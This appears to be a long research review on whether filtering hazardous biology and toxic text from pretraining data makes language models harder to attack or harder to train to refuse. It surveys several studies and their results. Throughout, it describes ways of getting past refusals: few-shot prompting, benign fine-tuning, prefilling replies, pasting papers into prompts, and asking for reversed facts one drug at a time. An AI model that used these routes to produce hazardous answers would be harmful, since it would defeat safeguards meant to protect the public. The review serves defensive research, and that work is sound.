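Compared with the baseline, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks. Both models resisted adversarial wording and disturbed activations fairly well. Circuit breaking worked on both, so the filtered model still responded to at least one kind of safety training. Training the models to answer harmful requests with plausible but wrong instructions did little to protect them.

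The filtered biothreat models still scored below their baseline after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology papers, whereas here about 1,200 steps removed most of the difference between the two models.

O'Brien and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge both whether the model refused and how correct and specific its reply was. A model that tried to help but knew little would get a lower score than one that helped competently. The filtered model's slight advantage under fine-tuning could therefore come from worse answers instead of more refusals. The few-shot result is harder to attribute to the grading, because the filtered model did worse even though the grading treats incompetent answers as safer.

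O'Brien and colleagues caution against assuming that these findings extend to large models. The comparison covers only two models, so the result is a warning that filtering can leave a model easier to talk into compliance, but it gives little basis for estimating how often that happens.

### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues propose that the results differ because filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. A model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, so removing those documents keeps the model from learning the fact. But being rude or going along with a harmful request doesn't require any particular fact. A model can pick up these tendencies from many kinds of text, or from a handful of examples in a prompt, so removing the worst documents gives little lasting protection.

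This fits the main findings fairly well. It explains why fine-tuning restored biothreat knowledge slowly but harmful compliance quickly, and why few-shot examples worked so well on a model trained on cleaner text. Filtering can still affect propensities, since Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter halved toxic output, but the claim is that the effect doesn't last once someone attacks the model.

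However, the evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing two very different experiments. The biothreat models had 6.9 billion weights and no chat training, and were tested with multiple-choice questions. The toxicity models had 1.7 billion weights and both chat and safety training, and were tested on their written replies. Any of these differences could account for some of the contrast. A better test would measure separately how often one filtered chat model attempts hazardous requests and how often its attempts are correct.

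The line between the two categories is also blurry. Detecting coded abuse requires knowledge of slang and stereotypes, which may be why Longpre and colleagues saw the largest losses on adversarial hate speech. A model can also sometimes infer harmful knowledge from harmless text, as attacks on the invented medical world in *Beyond Safe Data* showed.

### Words the model has seen anyway

Rathi and Radford explain the difference by how familiar the words are to the model. A good medical filter makes medical terms unfamiliar, so they stand out, but a model trained on text filtered for toxicity still knows most abusive wording from harmless text.

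O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is about whether unwanted output comes back under attack, while Rathi and Radford's explanation is about whether a filtered model can learn to refuse, so they could both be right about the existing experiments.

The two accounts make different predictions in cases that nobody seems to have tested. Suppose a developer used token removal to hide every slur from a model during pretraining. Using slurs is a propensity, so O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis predicts little lasting protection, and an attacker could probably restore the behaviour with a few examples. Rathi and Radford's account predicts that the same model would very easily learn to refuse any request containing a slur, because the word would stand out. If it did, that would show that familiarity matters for refusal training even when no scientific knowledge is involved.

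Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model only partly fits their account. Its training data still contained many medical words, much as toxicity-filtered data still contains abusive ones. But the model refused poorly only when trained on a refusal sentence, so vocabulary can't be the only factor.

### A biothreat request, taken apart

Suppose a user asks a filtered chat model how to make a flu virus spread more easily between people. The model can decline or try to help, and if it tries, its answer can be right or wrong. A biothreat filter mainly affects whether the answer is right. The model's tendency to try comes from instruction tuning, which rewards answering almost any question and can teach this tendency without virology data.

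So refusal training has much the same purpose in a filtered model as in an unfiltered one, which is to override the tendency to answer. The toxicity experiments suggest that filtering could make this harder, but biothreat filtering should cause less trouble because it removes a different kind of text. Toxicity filters remove examples of the bad behaviour itself, such as abuse and threats, while a biothreat filter targets technical terms and leaves in most writing about crime, violence and malice. A filtered model should therefore be about as able as any other to recognise the intent of a user who mentions wanting to start an epidemic.

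Dangerous requests are harder to recognize when the user states no intent and the danger lies entirely in the science. Declining is a propensity, but declining only the dangerous requests depends on knowing which biology is dangerous, so the distinction between knowledge and propensity doesn't settle whether a filtered model can refuse selectively. Rathi and Radford's account gives a clearer prediction, that the model's refusals would depend on how unfamiliar the wording is rather than how hazardous the question is.

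How much filtering weakens safety training also depends on how common the subject was in the unfiltered data. Li and colleagues got the lowest toxicity after steering when 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data, and toxicity rose again above that share. Biothreat text is much rarer, and the EleutherAI team's narrowest filter removed less than 1% of pretraining documents. If rare subjects have entangled representations, as the toy experiment suggests, even an unfiltered model may not represent biothreats very separately from other subjects. Filtering out biothreat text would then weaken refusal training less than filtering out toxic text does. This is speculative, since the toy model had only four dimensions and current models have thousands.

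The few-shot result may carry over to biology more directly. A filtered model could be easier to persuade to attempt a biothreat request, even if its refusal training looks successful on plain requests. Benign fine-tuning could also weaken its refusals, as it did in Maini and colleagues' models. In both cases, the attacker would get an answer from a model that lacks most of the relevant facts. That answer would be far less dangerous than a competent one, though not necessarily harmless.

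This makes attack success rates easy to misread for filtered models. If a grader counts every attempted answer as a success, a filtered model whose refusals have failed will look as dangerous as an unfiltered one. If the grader counts only correct answers, the same model will look safe, and a developer might not notice that its refusals have failed. O'Brien and colleagues' grading prompt already has the grader judge refusal and correctness separately, so researchers could report both figures for a model filtered for biothreat data.

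## What happens when the missing knowledge is supplied or worked out

An attacker who persuades a filtered model to attempt a biothreat request will usually get a poor answer, because the relevant science was filtered out of its training data. But the answer may already be in the prompt, for instance in a paper the user has pasted in, or the model may have inferred it from harmless text in its training data. Filtering can't help in either case, so whether the user gets a hazardous answer depends on safety training.

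### Pasting in the answer

*UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that developers still need to filter content while a model is in use, even if unlearning is perfect. Unlearning only changes what the model retains from training, and if a user puts the removed knowledge back into the prompt, the model can behave as if it had never lost it. The same reasoning applies to pretraining filters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, extends it to models that find the missing text themselves through online search.

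O'Brien and colleagues tested how their filtered models performed when the missing knowledge was supplied in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP-Bio collection of biothreat proxy papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a four-option question about each. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They told Claude to ask about the science of creating biothreats, not defending against them, and never to mention the paper. They also chose the letter of the correct answer in advance and asked Claude not to make that answer the longest, since picking the longest option works well on WMDP-Bio. They tested each model "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract added to the prompt.

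On the open-book version, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered baseline. This is expected because finding an answer in a paragraph is mostly reading comprehension, which the filter left intact. But the test probably overstates how much a pasted paper would help an attacker. A real project would involve combining many papers and noticing what they leave out, and a model with little background in virology might be much worse at that than at choosing among four answers.

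In an earlier version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues write that a model with a search tool may offer little extra help, since a person could use the same tool directly. That seems right for someone who can understand the papers the search finds, but it is less reassuring for a novice, who would mainly want the model to explain them.

They also see an advantage for developers who keep their weights private. Such a developer could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use research only when it serves trusted users. The model would then have less need to judge which virology questions are hazardous, because it couldn't answer the difficult ones without the database. But an untrusted user who had the right paper could paste it in, and only a refusal or an external filter would stop the model from helping.

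### Requests that come with their own answer

The open-book test can't show whether a filtered model would refuse, because none of the models it used had refusal training. If Rathi and Radford are right that filtered models learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, pasted text might make refusal easier, because an abstract about modifying a virus is full of terms the model has rarely seen. But the same model might also refuse a nurse who pastes in an abstract on vaccine side effects and asks for a summary.

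The request may also sound harmless, such as "list the steps in the method below", so the model has to infer the danger from the passage. Even ordinary models are unreliable at this. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that they responded safely every time when a short prompt stated the harmful request outright, but only 52% to 60% of the time when they had to infer it.

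### How circuit breaking works

O'Brien and colleagues tried to close this gap with circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal activations a model uses to write harmful text, however the attacker asks for it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method as an alternative to refusal training. Refusal training changes what a model writes, but the model can still produce the harmful answer if an attacker gets past the opening "I'm sorry".

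The method needs a set of harmful passages, a "retain" set of harmless ones, and two copies of the model. One copy stays frozen for reference, while the other has small trainable add-ons called adapters. Each training step works as follows:

1. Both copies read a harmful passage, and the training program compares their activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training lowers this number until it reaches 0.
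2. Both copies read a harmless passage, and the program measures the distance between their activations. Training keeps this distance small.
3. The program adds the two results into a single loss and adjusts the adapters to reduce it.

If **h** stands for activations on the harmful passage and **r** for activations on the harmless one, the loss at step *t* of *T* is

loss = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) · max(0, cos(**h**_original, **h**_new)) + α(*t*/2*T*) · ‖**r**_original − **r**_new‖

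where α is a constant. At the start, all the weight is on disrupting harmful text. By the end, the two parts have equal weight.

When the trained model starts producing harmful content, it tends to become incoherent rather than politely decline. Zou and colleagues suggest that training could instead push the activations towards a refusal, but they leave that for later work.

The method was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already had refusal training. When an attacker wrote the opening words of a harmful reply and let the model continue, the attack success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's score on a conversation test barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00.

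Zou and colleagues also tried to preserve the model's existing refusals. They removed the harmful requests from the training data and kept only the harmful replies, because a model that saw the request might refuse and never produce the activations they wanted to disrupt. They added examples of refusals to the retain set. The model can therefore still refuse as usual, with circuit breaking as a backup when refusal fails. This design looks sensible for a filtered chat model, but O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to biothreat-filtered base models, which had no refusals to preserve.

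### What circuit breaking added to the filters

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking by training adapters at six of their models' 32 layers. This made the filtered models less likely to answer the open-book questions correctly, even though the prompts contained the answers. It also made them more resistant to attacks that disturbed their activations and to few-shot prompts containing 16 worked examples of biothreat proxy questions, which had been a relative weakness of filtering alone. Filtering did better on average than circuit breaking against prompts that began with a computer-optimised string of nonsense.

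A model that has read very little hazardous biology can apparently still learn to react when a user pastes in a passage of it, which is encouraging for safety training on filtered models.

The test may have used passages that the models had already learned to scramble, because its abstracts came from the part of the WMDP-Bio collection labelled "forget", and O'Brien and colleagues use the same label for the harmful text in their circuit-breaking data. If so, new papers might get past the defence more often. The low score is also not evidence of selectivity, because the test had no matching set of harmless abstracts. A model that had lost the ability to read any virology paper would score as low as one that reacted only to hazardous ones. The comparison left out unfiltered models with circuit breaking, so we can't tell from it whether filtering made the open-book defence easier or harder to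 train.

When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking on the unfiltered model quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. But filtering fails when someone pastes the answer into the prompt, and circuit breaking still works in that case.

An attacker who fine-tunes the model and gives it a relevant paper can defeat the combination of data filtering and circuit breaking. After fine-tuning, every model could answer the open-book questions, including the filtered models with circuit breaking. Refusal training would probably fail in the same way, because fine-tuning easily removes refusals. The attack requires the ability to fine-tune the model, so it matters most when a developer releases the weights. A developer who keeps the weights private and screens fine-tuning requests can expect the combination to protect better.

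Circuit breaking also requires the developer to show the model examples of the hazardous text that filtering kept out of pretraining. The model probably learns few facts from these examples, because the loss never rewards predicting the passages, and circuit breaking lowered the filtered models' scores on proxy questions. But the developer must still assemble and guard a concentrated collection of hazardous material, which is tolerable for published proxy papers but much less so for real weapons information. Refusal training has an advantage here because its examples can contain the requests without the answers.

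### Working the answer out

A filter removes sentences that state a hazardous fact, but other sentences may imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives an example in which developers remove every statement of a fact about making a pathogen, but descriptions of standard laboratory methods still contain hints of it. If a model combined such hints during training, it would learn the fact even though no document stated it.

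The experiments used harmless puzzles. In one, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on distances and directions between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the mystery place, so no single distance revealed the answer. The model could often identify City 50337 as being in France and name a food eaten there. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where the researchers compared them, but both were unreliable, especially on complicated patterns. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) covers related cases, including models that can describe a behaviour after training only on examples of it.

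These models had also learned a lot of geography before they were given the distances. A biothreat filter removes some of the background knowledge needed to interpret the hints, so the same task should be harder for a filtered model.

### A world of invented drugs

*Beyond Safe Data* tests inference and refusal together. Li and colleagues (a different team from the one that added 4chan posts) built a synthetic world called MedSafetyWorld, with 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 outcomes, some of them harmful. Each link between a drug and an outcome can appear as a forward sentence, which starts from the drug and gives its effect, or as a reverse sentence, which starts from the effect and names a drug that causes it.

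Only reverse sentences about harmful outcomes count as hazardous, because a reader can learn from them how to hurt someone. Forward sentences about these outcomes count as benign because patients need to know about side effects.

The researchers pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text, then fine-tuned the models to answer benign questions and refuse reverse questions about harmful outcomes. All the models, including those pretrained on filtered data, learned to refuse these questions when asked directly.

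The researchers attacked the models either by starting the reply for them, with the word "The" or a tag that marked the reply as safe, or by fine-tuning them on harmless examples. An attack counted as a success only if the reply named a correct drug.

| Pretraining data | Success after starting the reply | Success after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
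| Hazardous sentences rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All sentences about harmful outcomes removed | Near zero | Near zero |
| Hazardous sentences removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The 30.6% is too high to be due to chance. With 20,000 links between single drugs and outcomes, each outcome has about 13 causes on average, so a drug picked at random would be right roughly once in 750 tries, or 0.13% of the time. The filtered model had worked out the answers, and only its refusals kept it from giving them.

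### Turning a fact around

The paper's sample sentences show how this could happen. In one, a drug called glynervoxil causes acute appetite loss. The filter keeps this sentence because it runs forward. In another, enhanced decision accuracy can be traced to a drug called normorainol. This sentence runs in reverse, but the filter keeps it because the outcome is safe.

The filter removes every sentence that starts from acute appetite loss and names glynervoxil as a cause. However, the model has seen thousands of safe facts stated in both directions and has learned that one direction implies the other, so it can infer the removed direction from sentences that say glynervoxil causes acute appetite loss.

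The model refuses when a user asks which drug causes acute appetite loss, but if an attacker starts the reply with "The", the model may continue with "glynervoxil".

Removing every sentence about harmful outcomes prevents this because it leaves no fact to reverse. But it also reduced general accuracy from 73.46% to 53.89%, and Li and colleagues conclude that the model had too little data left to answer safe questions well. Much of the drop may have a simpler explanation. The accuracy test included forward questions about harmful outcomes, which depend on the facts that the wider filter removed. If the three kinds of benign question had equal weight and similar scores, failing one kind entirely would by itself reduce 73.46% to about 49%. The model may therefore have mainly lost the ability to identify dangerous drugs rather than become worse at everything else, though that would still be a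 serious loss in a medical assistant.

The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because the paper describes the harmless examples in two ways. In one passage, they are safe questions in the reverse direction, which would give the model practice at the skill the attack needs. In another, they are forward questions about pairs of drugs, which would make the 43.2% more worrying.

### What the toy world says about refusal

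MedSafetyWorld gives direct evidence that a filtered model can learn to refuse questions whose answers the filter removed. The models had to answer reverse questions about safe outcomes while refusing similarly worded ones about harmful outcomes, and even the model that had read nothing about harmful outcomes learned to refuse the questions about them.

This was probably an easy version of the task. There are only 1,500 outcomes, and the fine-tuning data had about 20,000 examples, so most of the harmful outcomes in the test had probably appeared in the refusal examples. A model could have memorised which outcomes to refuse without learning anything about harm in general. For the model with the widest filter, refusing unfamiliar outcomes would also have worked, because its filter removed harmful outcomes and nothing else, a precision no biothreat filter has. The general accuracy score also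 combines wrong answers with unnecessary refusals, so it doesn't measure how often the models over-refused.

A filtered model shouldn't be judged only by its refusals of plain requests. Once the model has inferred the missing answer, only its refusals protect against harmful answers, so the filter and the refusals are not two independent layers of protection, even if the model refuses every direct question. The rate of harmful answers also depends on the attack. In a harder version of the world, where drugs act through an intermediate step, a model trained only after pretraining to judge its own safety gave harmful answers 64.2% of the time when the reply began with the safe tag and 2.2% of the time when it began with "The".

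The last row of the table shows that better safety training can make up for much of what filtering misses. Li and colleagues used the same data as for the ordinary filtered model but inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, at regular intervals in the text during both pretraining and fine-tuning. General accuracy was 75%, so the safety gain did not reduce the model's general knowledge.

The method has the same weakness as circuit breaking. On larger models trained on real web text, it worked well as long as the developer controlled both fine-tuning and the format of the model's replies. Without those controls, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

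### From invented drugs to real biology

Real models are often bad at reversing facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film (*Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). When asked who directed the film, a model was no more likely to produce her name than a random name.

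Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because so many facts are rare. Training on text in both directions helped a great deal. MedSafetyWorld has something like this remedy built in, since it states many safe facts both ways. It also repeats each link between a single drug and an outcome in 1,400 different wordings, far more than a model would see for an obscure fact about a pathogen. Attacks that rely on this kind of inference therefore probably succeed much more often in MedSafetyWorld than they would on a filtered biology model of similar ability.

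Hazardous biology also usually involves quantities, techniques and several steps that have to work together, rather than the name of one drug. Models in *Connecting the Dots* often failed to infer that kind of complicated structure. The filtered EleutherAI models, which were trained on real text, had chance-level cloze scores, which suggests that they worked out very little from the biology left in their data. But they were small, and GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 suggests that stronger models may infer more.

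The reversal problem gives only limited protection because an attacker can reverse the facts themselves. In MedSafetyWorld, the model should answer a benign question about what glynervoxil does. Someone with a list of drugs could ask about each in turn and pick out the harmful ones without making a request that the model had learned to refuse. A developer can stop this by also removing the forward facts, or by watching for suspicious patterns across many questions, but better refusals of individual questions won't help.

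## What the small-model results leave open about larger models

The filtered models that researchers have trained to refuse are small by current standards. The largest, from Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, had 1.8 billion weights, and the MedSafetyWorld models had 135 million. O'Brien and colleagues filtered models with 6.9 billion weights but didn't train them to refuse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion weights. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their strongest models.

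A larger model generally learns more from each example. That could help a filtered model learn a refusal rule from a few hundred refusals, but it could also help the model work out what the filter removed, or learn it from the few documents the filter missed. Almost all the evidence on how the effects of filtering change with model size is about knowledge, so it bears on refusal only indirectly.

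### What researchers measured at several sizes

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) covered the widest range of model sizes, with filtered and unfiltered models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The table compares its results with the other measurements. A larger rise in loss on a removed subject means the filter was more effective.

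| Measurement | Source | Sizes | As models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on medical text | Rathi and Radford | 61M to 1.8B | Filtering has more effect |
| Telling medical text from other text | Rathi and Radford | 61M to 1.8B | Filtered models catch up with the baseline |
| Loss on removed technical subjects | Roland and colleagues | 50M to 5B | Filtering has more effect |
| Fine-tuning needed to undo document filtering | Glarou and Jaggi | 113M to 1.03B | Roughly flat |
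| Telling neurology from infectious disease | Rathi and Radford | 61M | Unknown |
| Medical exams and written answers | Rathi and Radford | 1.8B | Unknown |
| Refusing medical questions | Rathi and Radford | 1.8B | Unknown |
| Biothreat proxy knowledge | O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9B | Unknown |

Token removal doubled the refusal rate in small models, but it can't double the rate in larger models that already refuse more than half the time without it. Comparing large models after different amounts of refusal training would show whether token removal still makes refusals easier to teach.

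The closest the results come to a trend in refusal is that the gap on the medical-text probe narrows as models grow. This suggests that a large filtered model would at least recognise the subject it is supposed to refuse, but even at 1.8 billion parameters, success on the probe poorly predicted how well refusal training worked.

Roland and colleagues' trend doesn't cover biothreats either, because in their scaling runs they kept virology in the data and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

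### The compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

To calculate the slowdown, the researchers trained unfiltered models of several sizes, plotted their loss against compute on logarithmic scales, and joined the points with straight lines. They then read off how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to match a filtered model's loss. At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and around 30-fold for document filtering.

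In these experiments, the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, so a model with twice the weights is trained on twice the text and needs four times the compute. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the compute would therefore be smaller by a factor of √7,000, or about 84. This means that a 1.8-billion-weight model trained with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million weights. For document filtering, the factor is √30, or about 5.5, and the equivalent unfiltered model has about 330 million weights.

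A filtered model would probably need far more than 7,000 times the compute to catch up with an unfiltered one, because filtered models improve more slowly on medical text as compute increases. If the filtered curve were half as steep as the unfiltered one, for instance, catching up would take 7,000², or 49 million, times the compute.

The 7,000 is also less secure than the 30. The smallest model in the scaling runs had 61 million weights, and the largest used about 890 times as much compute. An unfiltered model with 22 million weights is below that range, so the figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve past its last point. (The settings also list a 13-million-weight model, but the only use described for one is as a weak classifier.)

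Loss may also exaggerate the effect of token filtering. A token-filtered model is never trained to predict the word "botulism", so it gives the word a tiny probability whether or not it understands the context. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this makes raw loss favour loss masking, and they tested the largest models with exam questions partly to check. On two of the three exam sets, the token-filtered and document-filtered models both scored near chance, a much smaller difference than that between 7,000 and 30. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) dealt with the same problem by fitting a small correction to each model's word probabilities before measuring its loss.

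Filtering would have more effect on larger models if, as Roland and colleagues suggest, a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning general features of language, which a filtered model can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned those features, so more of its further progress depends on the subject-specific text that the filter removed. This explanation seems plausible, and it should apply to virology as much as to any other technical subject.

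But the slowdown can grow with model size even when the gap in loss stays fairly constant. Loss falls more and more slowly as models grow, so the same gap corresponds to a larger multiple of compute. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, document filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.39 at 113 million weights, 1.24 at 224 million, 1.37 at 521 million and 1.27 at about a billion, with no clear trend. With token removal, the gap widened from 2.39 at the smallest size to 2.61 at 521 million weights. It reached 3.04 at about a billion, but the filter was also set to remove more text at that size.

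### Putting the knowledge back

A model that has lost its refusals can still be fairly safe if the filtered-out knowledge is hard to restore, so it matters how that difficulty changes with model size. Glarou and Jaggi measured it by fine-tuning filtered models on medical papers from PubMed until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. They also tried to make restoring the knowledge harder with a method called DETER, which combines document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, the model takes one step in the reverse direction on some of the most medical documents that the filter removed, which makes it worse at predicting them.

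The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers it took to undo each method.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

With document filtering alone, the attacker's task got no harder as the models grew. The largest model was trained on about nine times as much text as the smallest, so the fine-tuning an attacker needed fell from about 0.006% of pretraining to 0.0005%. Rathi and Radford found a similar decline in relative terms, but it was steeper for a common unlearning method than for filtering.

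Suppression changed the trend, taking three times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone at the smallest model size and 20 times as much at the largest. The evidence is still limited because each result comes from one pretraining run and a gentler setting was used for the largest model. Even the 2.09 million fine-tuning tokens are only 0.01% of that model's pretraining data.

These absolute numbers look alarmingly small next to the 300 million tokens of biology papers that failed to fully restore O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. The difference probably comes mostly from the level of performance each filtered model had to reach. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, so a filtered model could catch up partly by getting used to how medical papers are written. Shilov and colleagues filtered biology articles out of Wikipedia and then fine-tuned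 on the same kind of article, which the unfiltered model had already seen in pretraining. Their filtered model needed about 85 million tokens to catch up, even though it had only 254 million weights.

Nobody has tested how suppression affects refusal training. If refusals depend on unfamiliar wording, suppression could weaken them, because the model reads text that filtering would have removed. It could also strengthen them, because the model learns to treat that text differently from other text.

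### Documents the filter misses

All filters let some hazardous text through. Filtering might become less effective for larger models if they can learn a lot from the few hazardous documents that remain.

Shilov and colleagues studied what happens when a filter misses documents, using a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the subject to remove and left a chosen share of the Spanish stories in the data. Filtering lost much of its effect when even a small share got through. Rathi and Radford got a similar result in medicine when they randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, and the first few added errors weakened filtering the most.

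Neither experiment shows that the problem gets worse with size. Shilov and colleagues argue that it does, based on research into data poisoning, where an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted documents needed stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. A filter that catches 98% of hazardous documents, as O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist did in testing, would miss ten times as many in a dataset ten times as large. To keep the number of missed documents constant, it would have to catch 99.8%.

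The comparison with poisoning is fairly loose, because an attacker's documents all teach the same simple behaviour, while the virology papers that a filter misses cover many different facts, and a model may see each fact only once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

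A developer can compensate for a mediocre classifier by lowering its threshold and removing more text. In experiments on models with up to 521 million weights, Rathi and Radford found that this worked better as models grew, because larger models could learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text. Removing more text also made the models somewhat worse at everything. For biothreats, the extra text removed would mostly be ordinary virology, which could easily lead to more over-refusal after safety training. A developer might therefore have to choose between a filter that still works for larger models and a model that can refuse selectively.

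Good training-data labels may also be harder to get for the strongest models. Rathi and Radford labelled their data using models far more capable than the ones they trained. A company training its most capable model so far has no stronger model to label the data, though recognising a virology paper may not require one.

The alternative to a more accurate filter is a training method that tolerates mistakes. Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, gives a model a small removable module for each dual-use subject and steers what the model learns about that subject into the module. Deleting the module removes most of the knowledge. They tested GRAM in models with 800 million weights, with only half the training data labeled. The filtered models predicted the removed subjects as well as the unfiltered baseline had after 85% of its training, so filtering had lost most of its benefit. The GRAM models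 predicted those subjects only as well as the baseline had after 60% of its training.

Shilov and colleagues' method works in a similar way and gives some evidence about the effect of model size. When it missed a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the finished model had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. As a share of the missed text, this leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The trend is encouraging, but these models are tiny, so it is only weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

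### Knowledge that comes back by other routes

Even a perfect filter leaves text from which a capable model might infer what is missing. The MedSafetyWorld models did this with invented drugs, but only after reading each fact in many different wordings. Rathi and Radford warn that the scaling trend could be "U-shaped", with filtering becoming more effective up to some model size and then less effective once models can learn dangerous skills from a few leftover examples or from material they find with a search tool. They recommend testing models with more than 7 billion weights.

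If this happens, a model that declines whatever looks unfamiliar would become more willing to answer as it inferred more about the subject, so the filter and the refusals would fail at about the same time. But its better understanding should also help it tell hazardous questions from harmless ones, if its refusal training requires that distinction. A small model shows neither effect clearly because it infers so little.

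A filtered model with search tools can look up the missing knowledge without having inferred it during training, much as it could read that knowledge in the prompt during the open-book test. Larger models are also better at planning searches and combining the results. As models grow, tests of what a filtered model can answer from memory therefore become less informative about models used as research agents.

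Filtering could still make misuse easier to detect, even if it no longer prevents it. A model trained without data on the subject has to look things up and reason through them at length before it can answer. Rathi and Radford point out that this gives a monitoring system much more to examine than a single question and a short reply. This helps only when the developer runs the model, or at least controls the monitoring.

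### Anthropic's reasons for not relying on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, makes the most direct claim about large models. In a post on X, apparently from early 2026, he wrote that the company had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided it wasn't the right fit.

Wei acknowledged the appeal of a model that couldn't help with a dangerous topic even if someone jailbroke it or stole its weights. But removing only very specific information, such as text directly about these weapons, had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results. More research might have improved them, but Wei thought success would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own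 research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, which are easier to update when someone finds a new attack.

Wei's phrase "relatively small effects" could describe much the same result that Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had reported in a weaker model. They found a 33% reduction in measured weapons knowledge, but their unfiltered model had little such knowledge to begin with.

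Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before changing position. The reply, which O'Brien gave in a personal capacity, listed several things that Wei had left out:

- How much related, legitimate knowledge did the models lose for each reduction in dangerous capability?
- Was the filter a simple blocklist or a careful process with several stages?
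- Did Anthropic replace the removed documents with harmless ones from nearby subjects, or fine-tune on extra safe data to repair the damage?
- Did the tests resemble textbook questions, or did experts design them to measure what a model can do as an agent?
- Did Anthropic run these experiments on large models or extrapolate from simpler ones?

The last question matters most for scaling. If Anthropic ran the experiments on large models, Wei's account is the best available evidence that narrow filtering becomes less effective as models get larger. If it extrapolated, the account adds little to the published small-model results. The question about replacement documents also matters for refusal, because a model trained on extra harmless virology should be better at telling benign questions from hazardous ones.

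O'Brien also proposed a way to avoid losing useful science. A developer could pretrain a model on filtered data and offer it to nearly everyone, then continue pretraining a copy on the removed material and give only registered users, such as biologists, access to that copy. O'Brien granted that people can reasonably debate filtering for models that stay on a company's servers, where other safeguards can protect them, but thought it was still needed for models whose weights anyone can download.

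Another participant in the discussion argued that filtering is redundant when a model can use tools to look up what it doesn't know. The developer then needs a safeguard to stop the model from doing so, and a safeguard that good would also stop an unfiltered model from answering. This argument is strong when the safeguard is reliable, but safeguards fail some of the time, and a filtered model whose safeguard fails still has to find the material and use it correctly.

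Wei's reasons are about how much capability remains after filtering and how much useful science is lost. None of these arguments concerns whether a filtered model would be harder to train to refuse, so Anthropic's decision is not evidence that filtering damaged refusals at large scale.

Anthropic's later post, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, calls filtering "a blunt instrument", mainly because it produces a single model with a fixed set of knowledge. The post presents GRAM as a cheaper way to serve both ordinary and trusted users. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and warns that some dual-use knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

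### Filtered models in use

Some large models have gone through both filtering and refusal training. The clearest case is gpt-oss-120b. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered this model's pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The model refused 47.1% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts.

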